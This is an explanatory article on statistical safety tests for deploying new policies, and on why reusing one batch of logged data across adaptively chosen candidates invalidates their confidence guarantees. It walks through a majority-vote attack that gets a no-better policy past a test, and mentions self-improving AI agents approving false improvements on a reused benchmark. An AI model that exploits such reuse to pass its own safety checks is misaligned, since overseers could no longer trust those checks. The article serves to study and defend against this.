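# Reusing one batch of data across many safety tests

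## Logged data, candidate policies and a single safety test

A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that chooses an action in each situation. Examples include a hospital's treatment protocol, a program that picks which offer a website visitor sees, and a language model that answers questions. Organisations usually keep records of what their policies did and how things turned out. Analysts can use those records to estimate how a different policy would perform before anyone deploys it. A safety test uses this estimate to decide whether to approve a candidate policy for deployment. It approves the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true performance exceeds a set threshold.

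Statisticians know how to make one such test on one batch of records reliable. But a system that keeps proposing policies often tests each of them on the same batch, and once its proposals depend on earlier results, the confidence level of the next test is no longer guaranteed.

### Testing on old records before deployment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) opens with the example of treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow some policy, and an analysis of past cases might suggest a better one. Trying the new policy on patients would show whether it is better, but could harm them if it is worse. Thomas therefore considers a new policy safe to deploy only if past data show with high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one.

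The commercial case has the same structure but lower stakes. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe recommendation systems at Adobe that they wanted to evaluate before paying for A/B tests, which are live trials that split users between two versions. In *The Certification Exponent*, Wang (2026) gives a more recent example, in which a team has trained a new dialogue policy and has a log of conversations from the deployed one. A wrong replacement is costly, so the team wants a rule that deploys a policy no better than the old one with probability at most δ, a small number chosen beforehand.

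Logged data are records of past episodes, usually collected under a different policy from the one being tested. An episode is one complete run of situations, actions and rewards. In the Adobe work, an episode covers all of one user's visits, with a reward of 1 each time the user accepts a recommendation. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, and a policy's performance is its expected return. The statistics below treat episodes as independent draws, so in the Adobe work the sample size n is the number of users, and a million page views from 2,000 users give an n of 2,000.

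A log shows what followed the old policy's actions, but the candidate would often have acted differently. Importance weighting corrects for this. For each step of an episode, the analyst divides the probability that the candidate would take the logged action by the probability that the old policy took it, then multiplies the episode's return by the product of these ratios. Suppose the old policy showed each of two offers with probability 0.5, and the candidate would show the first with probability 0.9. Episodes with the first offer count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and episodes with the second count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Since each offer appears in half the log on average, the expected value of the weighted average is 0.9 times the first offer's mean return plus 0.1 times the second's, which is the candidate's true performance. The method works only if the old policy gave some probability to every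 action the candidate might take, and over long episodes the product of ratios can become enormous.

### One test, step by step

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) developed a complete procedure that uses such estimates in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user supplies the logged data, a performance threshold and an allowed error δ.

1. Split the episodes at random into a training set, with one fifth of them, and a test set with the rest.
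2. Search the training set for a single candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance from the test set, at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at or above the threshold, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For each policy it considers, the search in step 2 uses the training data to predict the lower bound that a test set of the available size would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. With few training episodes, the search overfits and picks policies that look certain to pass but then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how far the candidate may move from the initial policy. Overfitting at this stage wastes an opportunity to improve, but it does not make the procedure unsafe,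 because the test set is not used to choose the candidate.

The procedure makes a mistake only when the candidate's true performance is below the threshold but its lower bound is at or above it. The bound must then be higher than the true performance. A valid bound at level 1 − δ is too high with probability at most δ, so the procedure makes a mistake with probability at most δ. Thomas also tried using all the data both to choose the candidate and to test it, and found in preliminary experiments that the error rate was much too high.

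Step 3 leaves open which bound to use, and the choice strongly affects how much data is required. Thomas and colleagues compare an exact concentration inequality, which makes no false assumptions about the data, with two approximations: Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the mean by resampling the data. On simulated data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, a 95% bound from the exact inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap erred close to the permitted 5% of the time. The zero error rate means that the exact bound is lower than it has to be, so the test rejects good candidates. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill, no change of policy passed the test using the exact bound with 50 episodes, but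 a change could pass with 900.

This design is still in use. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits its data this way to certify improvements over a baseline. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply it to language models with the sign reversed, so a model passes if an upper bound on its average harmfulness stays below a limit. None of their 30 trials with a small model at δ = 0.1 returned an unsafe model. That agrees with the theory, but 30 trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above roughly 9.5% at 95% confidence. Harmfulness here means the score from a cost model trained on human judgements, so the guarantee covers actual harm only to the extent that the score measures it accurately.

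### What the confidence level covers

In a single safety test, the candidate and δ are fixed and the test data are random. "95% confidence" means that if the test set were collected repeatedly, the computed bound would be at or below the candidate's true performance in at least 95% of the draws. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 for an executive. The researcher can report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, but not that the new policy will reach 0.8 with probability 0.95, because nothing random is left once the bound has been computed, and the true performance either is at least 0.8 or is not.

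A candidate found by a search is random, because a different training set would have produced a different one. The test's guarantee still holds as long as the training and test sets are independent. Given the training set, the candidate is fixed and the test data are still a fresh draw, so the guarantee holds for every possible training set and therefore overall.

The confidence level also does not give the share of approved policies that are safe. The test limits the chance that an unsafe candidate passes, but the chance that a passing candidate is safe also depends on how often the proposer (whoever or whatever chooses the next candidate) offers safe ones. If a proposer offered only unsafe policies, and the test wrongly passed each with 5% probability, about 50 of 1,000 candidates would pass, even with separate test data for each, and all of them would be unsafe.

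All of this assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the logged data. Thomas points out that if bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its data, the estimate for a policy that prescribes the drug will be too optimistic. Chittepu and colleagues make the same assumption about users' prompts, and warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. More data from before such changes does not help with either problem.

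### Hoeffding's inequality and a worked example

The simplest exact bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random variables, with each Xᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let S be their sum. For any t > 0, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it,

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

When every score lies between 0 and 1, the sum in the denominator is n. Dividing S by n to get an average, and measuring the overshoot t on the scale of that average, gives

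P(sample average − true average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t, we get a lower bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at least the sample average minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The formula uses only the range of the scores and the number of records, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Suppose a test scores a candidate on each record, giving 1 if it does better than the current policy and 0 if it does worse, with no ties. The candidate is safe if its true share of wins exceeds 0.5, and it passes if its share of wins in the sample is at least 0.55. An unsafe candidate has a true share of at most 0.5, so it can pass only if its sample share is at least 0.05 above its true share. By Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.05, the probability of this is at most exp(−0.005n).

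For an error of 5%, exp(−0.005n) must be at most 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln(20)/0.005 ≈ 599.1. One test therefore needs 600 records, and the candidate must win on at least 330 of them. At this sample size the Hoeffding margin √(ln(20)/1200) is just under 0.05, so a sample share of 0.55 is just enough to put the 95% lower bound above one half.

Requiring 600 records is conservative. A candidate that wins exactly half the time has about a 0.8% chance of reaching 330 wins out of 600, well under the 5% allowed. An analyst who accepts the normal approximation could keep the error near 5% with about 271 records and the same 55% pass mark. Hoeffding's version needs more data, but it extends easily to many tests at once.

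Some safe candidates also fail the test. One with a true share of 0.60 fails with probability at most 5%, by the same inequality applied to the other tail. A candidate with a true share of 0.52 is also safe by definition, but it passes only about 8% of the time with 600 records. "No Solution Found" is therefore weak evidence against a candidate, because there may have been too few records to show a small improvement.

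### Several candidates on the same records

When a system tests more than one candidate, the per-test error is the probability that a given test approves an unsafe candidate. The whole-run error is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate is approved across all the tests. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that tests two policies on all the data and returns a policy if at least one passes. Each test errs with probability at most δ, but the system fails if either test errs, so its error can be as large as 2δ. Their own procedure avoids this problem by testing only one candidate. Daedalus and Daedalus2, the incremental versions in the same paper, repeat the procedure as new episodes arrive, so the distinction matters again.

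By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k tests with per-test error at most δ, the whole-run error is therefore at most kδ. The bound holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters here because tests on shared records are usually correlated. If two errors tend to happen on the same sample, the sum counts that sample twice, so the bound overstates the whole-run error but remains valid.

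Suppose someone writes down 100 candidates before looking at the test data and then tests all of them on the same records. With 600 records, each test errs with probability at most 0.05, so the union bound on the probability of any error is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To limit the probability of any error to 5%, each test may err with probability at most 0.0005. With n records, this requires 100 × exp(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(2000)/0.005 ≈ 1,520.2, so the tests need 1,521 shared records.

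A hundred times as many candidates thus require only about two and a half times as many records. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each doubling of the list adds about 139 records. A list of 10,000 candidates would need 2,442 records.

These small penalties depend on the list being fixed in advance. Each term in the union bound is the error probability of a particular candidate, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds that probability only if the test data did not influence the choice of candidate. Picking a winner from the list afterwards is allowed because the bounds hold for all the candidates at once.

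*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluates policies for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model drafts N answers to a prompt and a scoring model selects one. Each value of N defines a different policy. The method evaluates a fixed grid of values for N on the same data and computes simultaneous lower bounds on their improvement over N = 1. It chooses the value with the highest bound, or stays with N = 1 if no bound is positive. The bounds account for the dependence between the tests instead of adding up the errors. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of large samples, whereas the figure of 1,521 is valid at exactly that sample size.

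## How choices based on earlier results invalidate later tests

Testing a list of candidates fixed in advance requires few extra records, but few proposers work from such a list. Most test one candidate and use its score to decide what to try next. If they test the later candidates on the same records, the union bound no longer applies.

### Three sources of false approval

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that keep modifying their own prompts, code or tools and check each modification against the same benchmark. It names three ways this loop can approve a modification that isn't a real improvement.

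Choosing the best of several candidates within a round favours those with lucky scores. If 100 candidates each have a true win rate of 50%, the highest scorer will typically win on about 53% of 1,521 records.

Repeated testing can also let an unsafe candidate pass, even when a system draws fresh records for every test. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

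Sun and colleagues call the remaining source "adaptive dependence", which occurs when the proposer uses earlier results on a set of records to design a candidate, then tests the candidate on those same records.

The union bound handles both selection and repetition because it covers every candidate on a fixed list at once. Sun and colleagues point out that both problems would exist even with new data in every round. Adaptive dependence comes only from reuse, and dividing the allowed error δ among the k tests does not remove it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the union bound to split an error budget over candidates, and states that the split is valid only if the system freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it.

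### The step of the proof that fails

For k candidates fixed in advance, the proof for the running example has three steps.

1. Take a candidate c with true share of wins p(c). Its results on the n test records are independent, and each is a win with probability p(c).
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its sample share exceeds p(c) by 0.05 or more is at most exp(−0.005n).
3. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of the k candidates is at most k × exp(−0.005n).

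In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) define the candidate in round t of the adaptive case as a function of all earlier candidates and their scores, cₜ = A(c₁, R₁, …, cₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁), where A is the proposer's method and each R is a reported score. The scores come from the test records, so cₜ is also a function of those records.

Step 1 fails because cₜ depends on which records are in the sample. Its results on those records therefore need not be independent, and its chance of a win on each need not be p(cₜ). Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies in step 2. The union bound in step 3 still holds, because it doesn't require independence, but step 2 no longer bounds the probabilities it adds up.

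Test records are still a fresh draw after a search on separate training data, but not once earlier scores on those records are known. Someone who knows that the first candidate won on 52% of the records knows that the sample probably contains more situations that suit this candidate than a typical sample would, and can propose a second candidate that mostly acts the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem. Each step of an analysis has a guarantee for every fixed sequence of earlier outputs, but the analyst runs the step on outputs that depend on the data.

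Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example in which two questions about a data set are enough to produce a badly wrong result. The first question is designed so that the low-order digits of the average reveal every record in the sample. The second gives a score of 1 to exactly those records and 0 to everything else. Its sample average is 1, while its true average is close to 0 if the population is varied enough. Smith admits that the example looks contrived. With more tests, however, a proposer can produce seriously misleading results even when scores are limited to 0 and 1, a restriction that seems to rule out the two-question example.

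### A majority-vote attack on the running example

Suppose that every situation offers two actions, exactly one of which beats the current policy. A fair coin toss decides which one, and nothing in the situation helps predict it. Every policy then has a true share of wins of exactly one half, so no candidate is safe. The test uses 1,521 records, all from different situations, and a pass mark of 0.55. These numbers keep the whole-run error at or below 5% for 100 candidates fixed in advance. The proposer sees every score and proceeds as follows.

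1. Submit 99 candidates, each of which picks one of the two actions at random for each situation, and note their scores.
2. Flip every candidate that scored below one half, so that it takes the other action everywhere. A candidate that won on 48% of the records now wins on 52%, and the proposer knows this without another test.
3. Submit a hundredth candidate that takes, in each situation, the action that most of the 99 choose after the flips.

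The expected score of this last candidate follows from two calculations, the first of which is for a single random candidate. Its wins minus its losses on n records have mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and the absolute value of this difference averages about √(2n/π). Flipping makes any negative difference positive, so after step 2 the candidate's wins exceed its losses by about √(2/(πn)) per record on average. With n = 1,521 this is 0.0205, so the candidate wins on about 51% of the test records.

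The second calculation concerns the votes on a single test record. Count each vote for the winning action as +1 and each vote for the losing action as −1, and let k be the number of voters, here 99. The sum of the votes has mean k√(2/(πn)), about 2.03, and standard deviation of about √k, or 9.95. The majority is right when the sum is positive. By the normal approximation, the probability of this is

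Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 99 voters and 1,521 records, this is Φ(0.204) ≈ 0.58.

The vote therefore wins on about 883 of the 1,521 records, and 837 are enough to pass. Its sample share has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 across test sets, so it passes almost every time. The lower confidence bound, already corrected for 100 candidates, is about 0.53 for a policy whose true share is 0.50. Step 1 of the proof relied on the chance of a win on a test record being equal to the true share, but for the vote that chance is 0.58 on a test record and 0.50 on a new one.

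Blum and Hardt devised this attack for machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows how accurate they are on hidden labels. They call it the boosting attack, while *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls it the majority attack. Blum and Hardt's version discards the entries that score worse than chance instead of flipping them. That leaves about half the voters, and in the running example the expected share falls to about 0.56, still above the pass mark.

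Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The final entry scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but close to chance on the other 8,000 labels. The leaderboard rounded scores to five decimal places, as the competition host Kaggle did, but this did not stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 0.026 for 1,521 records. Their remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin.

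In the university lecture *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) use a vote that gives more weight to classifiers with more extreme scores. With 1,000 records and 100 queries, this vote overestimates the true score by about 0.10. The formula above, which weights every classifier equally, also gives about 0.10 for those numbers.

### Why the bias grows like √(k/n)

Each flipped candidate adds a small advantage to the vote, of order 1/√n, which is the size of the sampling noise in a single score. The advantages of k candidates add up to order k/√n. The random disagreement among the voters grows only like √k, because their errors partly cancel. The ratio of the total advantage to the disagreement is therefore of order √(k/n).

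When the best candidate is chosen from a fixed list, only that candidate's random error affects the result, and the highest of k noisy scores exceeds the true value by only about √(ln k/n). The union bound requires enough records to cover this smaller bias. For each number of tests, the table uses the number of records that the union bound requires. Every candidate has a true share of 0.50, and the pass mark is always 0.55.

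| Tests | Records required by the union bound | Expected sample share, best of a fixed list | Expected sample share, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,521 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 2,442 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The best of a fixed list stays below the pass mark, while the vote rises further above it as the number of tests grows. A tester would need about 40 records per random candidate, or roughly 4,000 for 99 candidates, to bring the vote's expected share down to 0.55, and the vote would still pass about half the time.

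The correction for 100 candidates fails because it counts only the tests that were run. The last candidate was one of 2⁹⁹ possible votes, one for each pattern of flips, and the test data determined which one the proposer submitted. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) describes adaptive analysis as a hidden multiple-comparisons problem. The comparisons include every analysis the analyst would have run if the sample had been different, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of adaptive choices. The paper calls this the "garden of forking paths", a name it takes from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

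### Ordinary searches have the same effect

Choices based on earlier results can invalidate later tests even when nobody intends an attack. Suppose a marketing team divides its customers into 99 segments of about 15 records each and starts with a policy that shows everyone in a segment the same offer. The team scores this policy on the 1,521 test records. It then switches the offer in one segment at a time, tests each new policy, and keeps the change if the score rises, which takes 100 tests in total, including the first.

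If neither offer is really better in any segment, every version of the policy has a true share of one half. But in each segment the team keeps the offer that happened to do better on about 15 records. The policy's expected share on the sample therefore passes 0.55 about halfway through the segments and ends at about 0.60, higher than the majority vote's. Like the attacker, the team has made the error of adding up many small pieces of luck from one sample.

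Freedman's paradox, which David Freedman published in 1983, is a well-known case in statistics. An analyst fits a regression with many explanatory variables, drops those that are not statistically significant, and refits the equation to the same data. The second fit can show significant relationships even when none of the variables is related to the outcome. In machine learning, Dwork and colleagues' holdout paper lists tuning a model's settings, selecting features and deciding when to stop training as common ways of reusing a test set adaptively. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that when AI agents searching for forecasting methods repeatedly consult a holdout and revise the method in response, the holdout becomes part of the search.

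Many searches do less damage than the two in this example. Some of the changes they keep are real improvements, and a search that tries only a few similar candidates benefits less from chance than one that combines 99 unrelated ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which reusing benchmarks often caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. However, a safety test's maximum error rate must hold whatever the proposer does, and evidence that most proposers do little harm can't guarantee that.

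### The general problem: adaptive data analysis

Adaptive data analysis means asking a series of questions about one data set, where each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) formalized it in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) still define it in essentially the same way in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*.

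The problem has two parties. A mechanism, which is any procedure for answering questions, holds n records drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A proposer cannot see the records and learns about them only through the mechanism's answers. In each of k rounds:

1. The proposer chooses a function q that assigns each possible record a number between 0 and 1. The choice may depend in any way on the earlier questions and answers.
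2. The mechanism returns a number a, its estimate of the average of q over the whole population.

A question of this form is called a statistical query. A safety test on mean performance is one, where q is 1 if the candidate wins on a record and 0 if it loses, so its population average is the candidate's true share of wins. Returns on another bounded scale also fit the definition after rescaling.

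Smith defines a mechanism as accurate to within a tolerance τ, with error probability δ, if the probability that all k answers in a run are within τ of the population averages is at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every distribution of records and every method of choosing queries, so the guarantee applies whether a deliberate attacker or a marketing team chooses them.

The simplest mechanism answers a query q with its average over the n records. Dwork and colleagues note that if the proposer fixes all k queries beforehand, a sample size of order ln(k)/τ² is enough to answer them to within τ. If the proposer chooses queries based on earlier answers, the required sample grows in proportion to k, so this mechanism does no better than using fresh records for each query.

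In their paper's own small demonstration, an analyst has n records of d unrelated attributes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst finds the sign of each attribute's sample average, then combines the attributes into one index, using those signs as weights and scaling the index to variance 1. The index's true average is zero, but its expected sample average is √(2d/(πn)). The same expression appears inside Φ in the majority-vote calculation, with attributes here in place of voters.

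The definition does not require the mechanism to return the sample average. Dwork and colleagues found that n records can support far more adaptive queries when the mechanism gives slightly altered answers than when it gives exact averages.

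## Fresh data for each test, and algorithms that keep the old data

Altering the answers is a recent idea. An older remedy keeps the answers exact but tests each candidate on data that played no part in choosing it. Dwork and colleagues call this the textbook advice. If collecting new data costs too much, the tester can use data splitting, dividing the existing log at random into separate batches beforehand. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), data splitting was until recently the only known safe way to handle arbitrary dependence between the steps of an analysis.

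### Why new records restore the guarantee

Before test t, the proposer has seen a history of results and chosen a candidate cₜ. Given that history, cₜ is a fixed policy with a fixed true share of wins, p(cₜ). The records in batch t are independent of everything that came before, so the candidate wins on each of them with probability p(cₜ). This is step 1 of the proof for a fixed list, and this step fails when data is reused. Hoeffding's inequality then limits this test's chance of error to δ after any history, and therefore to δ overall. The union bound adds up the chances of error of the k tests as before.

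The tester must fix the size of each batch before looking at it, because someone who keeps adding records until a candidate passes is really running many tests. The proposer must not see the batch before the test. Afterwards, its records can join the training data used to search for later candidates, but the tester does not use them to test those candidates.

In the running example, 100 tests on separate batches of 600 records take 60,000 records. This limits each test's chance of error to 5% but does not guarantee any such limit for the whole run. Keeping the whole run's chance of error at 5% means limiting each test's to 0.05%, which takes 1,521 records per test, or 152,100 in total. If the 100 candidates were fixed in advance, they could share a single batch of 1,521 records.

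The independence of the batches helps only slightly. If each test errs with probability at most ε, whatever happened in earlier tests, the chance that 100 tests produce no errors is at least (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. That allows ε to rise from 0.0005 to 0.000513, which saves five records per test.

*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for estimates. If batch j has bⱼ records, all k answers are within α of the truth with probability at least 1 − β when the sum of exp(−2bⱼα²) over the batches equals β/2. The formula halves β because an estimate can be too high or too low. With α and β both at 0.05 and 100 equal batches, each query needs 1,659 records. A safety test needs fewer records because only a score that is too high can lead to the approval of an unsafe candidate.

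When records arrive over time, splitting also causes delays, because the next step may have to wait for a full batch. A service that logs 200 usable records a day would take almost eight days to collect each batch of 1,521, and just over two years to collect enough for all 100 tests.

Splitting a log of fixed size makes each test less precise. Smith gives the expected error of splitting as order √(k ln k/n) for k tests and n records. Dividing 1,521 records among 100 tests leaves 15 for each. The Hoeffding margin is then 0.503, so even a candidate that won on all 15 records could not pass.

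### Fewer batches when choices come in rounds

Many proposers respond to results in rounds. A team might submit 20 candidates, study all the scores together and then submit 20 more. Within a round, the candidates form a fixed list because none depends on another's score. The tester therefore needs a new batch only at the start of each round, and every test in the round can share it.

For k tests in r rounds, the running example needs r batches of ln(k/0.05)/0.005 records each. The table shows how many records 100 tests need with a whole-run error of 5%.

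| How the proposer uses results | Batches | Total records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes all 100 candidates in advance | 1 | 1,521 |
| Reacts once (two rounds) | 2 | 3,042 |
| Reacts four times (five rounds) | 5 | 7,605 |
| Reacts nine times (ten rounds) | 10 | 15,210 |
| Reacts to every result | 100 | 152,100 |

The majority-vote attack has only two rounds, because the 99 random candidates do not depend on each other's scores. A second batch of 1,521 records is enough to stop it. On those records, the vote wins about half the time and has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching the pass mark.

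Reordering a search can also reduce the number of rounds it needs. The marketing team that switched one segment's offer at a time used 100 rounds. But the segments do not overlap, so the effect of switching one segment's offer does not depend on the other segments' offers. The team could test all 99 switches against the original policy in one round, combine those that raised the score, and test the combination on a second batch.

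Dwork and colleagues prove that a sample of order r ln(k)/τ² is enough to answer k queries to within τ in r rounds, which matches the total data needed for r separate batches. Their method works even if nobody knows where one round ends and the next begins, but it needs a limit on the number of rounds.

### Counting the rounds in a program

When a program chooses the queries, its source code can show how many rounds it uses. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper bound on this number.

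1. Draw a graph with one node for each line that assigns a value, and mark the nodes that query the data.
2. Connect two nodes if one value may affect the other, either by entering its formula or by deciding whether the program reaches that line.
3. Label each node with a limit on how often the program can execute it, taking loops into account.
4. Look for the route that passes through the most queries without visiting any node more often than its label allows. The number of queries on that route bounds the number of rounds.

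In one of their examples, an algorithm makes k separate queries in a loop, adds up the answers, and uses the sum in a final query. It makes k + 1 queries in total, but no chain of dependent queries is longer than two, so it has two rounds.

Liu and colleagues prove that the bound is never too low, but it can be too high. For example, if a program takes one branch on even passes through a loop and another on odd passes, AdaptFun assumes that either branch could run on every pass and estimates about twice the true number of rounds. An overestimate wastes records but does not weaken the guarantee. The bound was tight for most of the 25 test programs. Three programs with complicated nested loops took too long to analyse, and a coarser version of the tool handled those.

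The number of rounds helps decide which remedy to use. Liu and colleagues compare the square root of the number of queries with the number of rounds times the square root of the logarithm of the number of queries. If the first figure is much larger, they split the data. If it is much smaller, they add random noise to the answers. For 1,000 queries, the first figure is about 32, while the second is about 5 with two rounds and about 2,600 with 1,000 rounds. They call this a rough rule because it leaves out the constants in the underlying theorems.

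They then measured the error of 17 analysis programs with and without such remedies. With the programs' size parameters at 1,000, the two-round example had an error of 0.050 using plain averages, 0.031 with noise and 0.028 with splitting. In a logistic regression in which each step depended on the previous one, splitting reduced the error only from 0.216 to 0.209, while noise reduced it to 0.014. Splitting had the lowest error in two of the 17 programs and tied for the lowest in one other, while noise was best in 12. With the parameters at 10, splitting gave the two-round example a larger error than plain averages did. These are average errors on generated data, so they help in choosing between remedies but do not show how often a safety test would approve an unsafe candidate.

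When a person studies the results and thinks of something new, there is no source code to analyse. The tester can still limit the number of rounds by withholding all scores until the proposer has submitted the full list for the current round.

### Daedalus: new test data after each approval

Thomas and colleagues built an incremental algorithm, Daedalus, on their single-test procedure. Daedalus gets new records from the system it is improving. It starts with empty training and test sets and a list of approved policies that contains only the current one. It then repeats four steps.

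1. Run the approved policy with the best predicted performance for a set number of episodes.
2. Add one fifth of the new episodes to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search the training set for a candidate, and test it on the whole test set at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. If the candidate passes and its predicted performance is higher than that of every approved policy, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise, keep the test set.

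After a failure, the algorithm tests the next candidate on many of the same records as the last one, but a run of failures does not invalidate the later tests. Imagine a copy of the algorithm that always continues as if the candidate had failed, whatever the test set contains. The copy's candidates depend only on the training data, so they form a list that is fixed regardless of the test records. The real algorithm proposes the same candidates until its first approval. If that approval is a mistake, an unsafe candidate on the copy's list must have passed its test. By the union bound, the probability of this within k tests is at most kδ.

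A run of failures can happen in only one way, so the proposer could have planned for it before the first test. In the running example, 1,521 test records are enough for up to 100 tests if testing stops at the first approval. The same candidate may be retested several times as the test set grows, as long as each attempt counts as a test.

An approval is different because it can come at any point in the run and changes which policy collects the next data. If the test set is emptied at that point, later candidates are tested only on new records, so the argument can start again.

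### A correction to the published bound

Thomas and colleagues guarantee that the probability of adding an unsafe policy in any one iteration is at most δ. For k iterations together, the published paper mistakenly gives a bound of min{1, 2δ}, which Thomas (2017) corrects to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the published bound would limit the error probability for the whole run to 10% however long the algorithm ran, whereas the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 iterations. Thomas adds that the corrected bound may not be tight, and leaves open whether the smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ also holds.

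Even with the corrected bound, the error in a later iteration can exceed δ when approvals are possible along the way. Suppose the first candidate is safe and passes half the time. If it fails, the algorithm keeps the records and tests an unsafe candidate that would pass with probability δ over all samples, almost always on those where the first candidate fails. If the first candidate passes, the algorithm tests a different unsafe candidate on new records, where it passes with probability δ. The second iteration then approves an unsafe policy with probability close to δ + δ/2, because the first case contributes nearly δ and the second contributes δ/2.

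A tester can avoid this problem by giving each stretch between approvals its own share of the allowed error. Suppose a run has at most 100 tests and stops if it reaches a fifth approval. It then has at most five stretches, and each is allowed a 1% chance of error. Since a stretch could contain all 100 tests, it needs ln(100/0.01)/0.005 records, or 1,843 after rounding up. The whole run needs at most 9,215 records, compared with 152,100 if every test used a new batch.

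### Daedalus2: keeping all the test data

Emptying the test set discards a lot of data when one approval takes many episodes. On Mountain Car, the single-test procedure with the exact bound needed 400 episodes to improve the policy safely, even with a search designed to limit overfitting. Daedalus would add 50 episodes per iteration on that problem and start again with an empty test set after every approval. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend Daedalus2, which never empties the test set.

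Old test records can then influence the candidates they later judge:

1. The test records from the first iteration determine whether the first candidate passes.
2. That result affects which policy runs next.
3. The episodes from that policy enter the training set.
4. The training set determines the second candidate.
5. The second candidate faces a test set that still contains the records from the first iteration.

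After a failure, the algorithm continues with the old policy, just as the imaginary copy would. With the exact bound, Daedalus2's safety guarantee therefore holds only until its first change of policy. Daedalus2 also uses the test records to predict which approved policy is best, and this creates another, smaller dependence.

Thomas and colleagues accept this for practical reasons. They expect the old test records to do little to bias the search towards candidates that score well on those same records. Keeping the records lets the test set grow with every iteration, which tightens the bounds. They also expect the exact bound to be so conservative that its margin is far larger than the added error.

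They tested Daedalus2 at δ = 0.05 on a small grid maze, on Mountain Car and on a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data. They used three kinds of confidence bound and two ways of searching for candidates. Daedalus2 never approved an unsafe policy in the maze or the advertising simulation. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every combination of bound and search method, against the permitted 5%.

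These results are encouraging but do not measure the effect of reuse. Thomas and colleagues did not run Daedalus alongside Daedalus2, so there is no fresh-data error rate to compare with. The advertising results come from only ten trials for each combination. Even if the true failure rate were 25% per trial, all ten would succeed about 6% of the time.

The Mountain Car figure also seems to be an error rate per test. It comes from 100 trials, so a single failed trial would make the rate per trial 1%. Each trial had up to 18 iterations, so an error rate just under 0.6% per test could mean a mistake in as many as 11% of the trials.

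Conservative bounds explain only part of the low error rates. The exact bound is loose enough to absorb some bias from reuse, but the bootstrap has little margin, and its error rate also stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car. A more likely explanation for the bootstrap is that most candidates were better than the initial policy. The threshold was that policy's estimated performance, so approving a better policy was not an error, even if the test was biased.

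### SPIN: reuse when conditions change

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, made the same choice in a harder setting. Their algorithm, SPIN, is meant for systems that change smoothly over time, such as a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies. It estimates how each policy would have performed in past episodes, fits a trend to those estimates and forecasts performance in the next few episodes. A candidate policy passes if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound for the existing safe policy.

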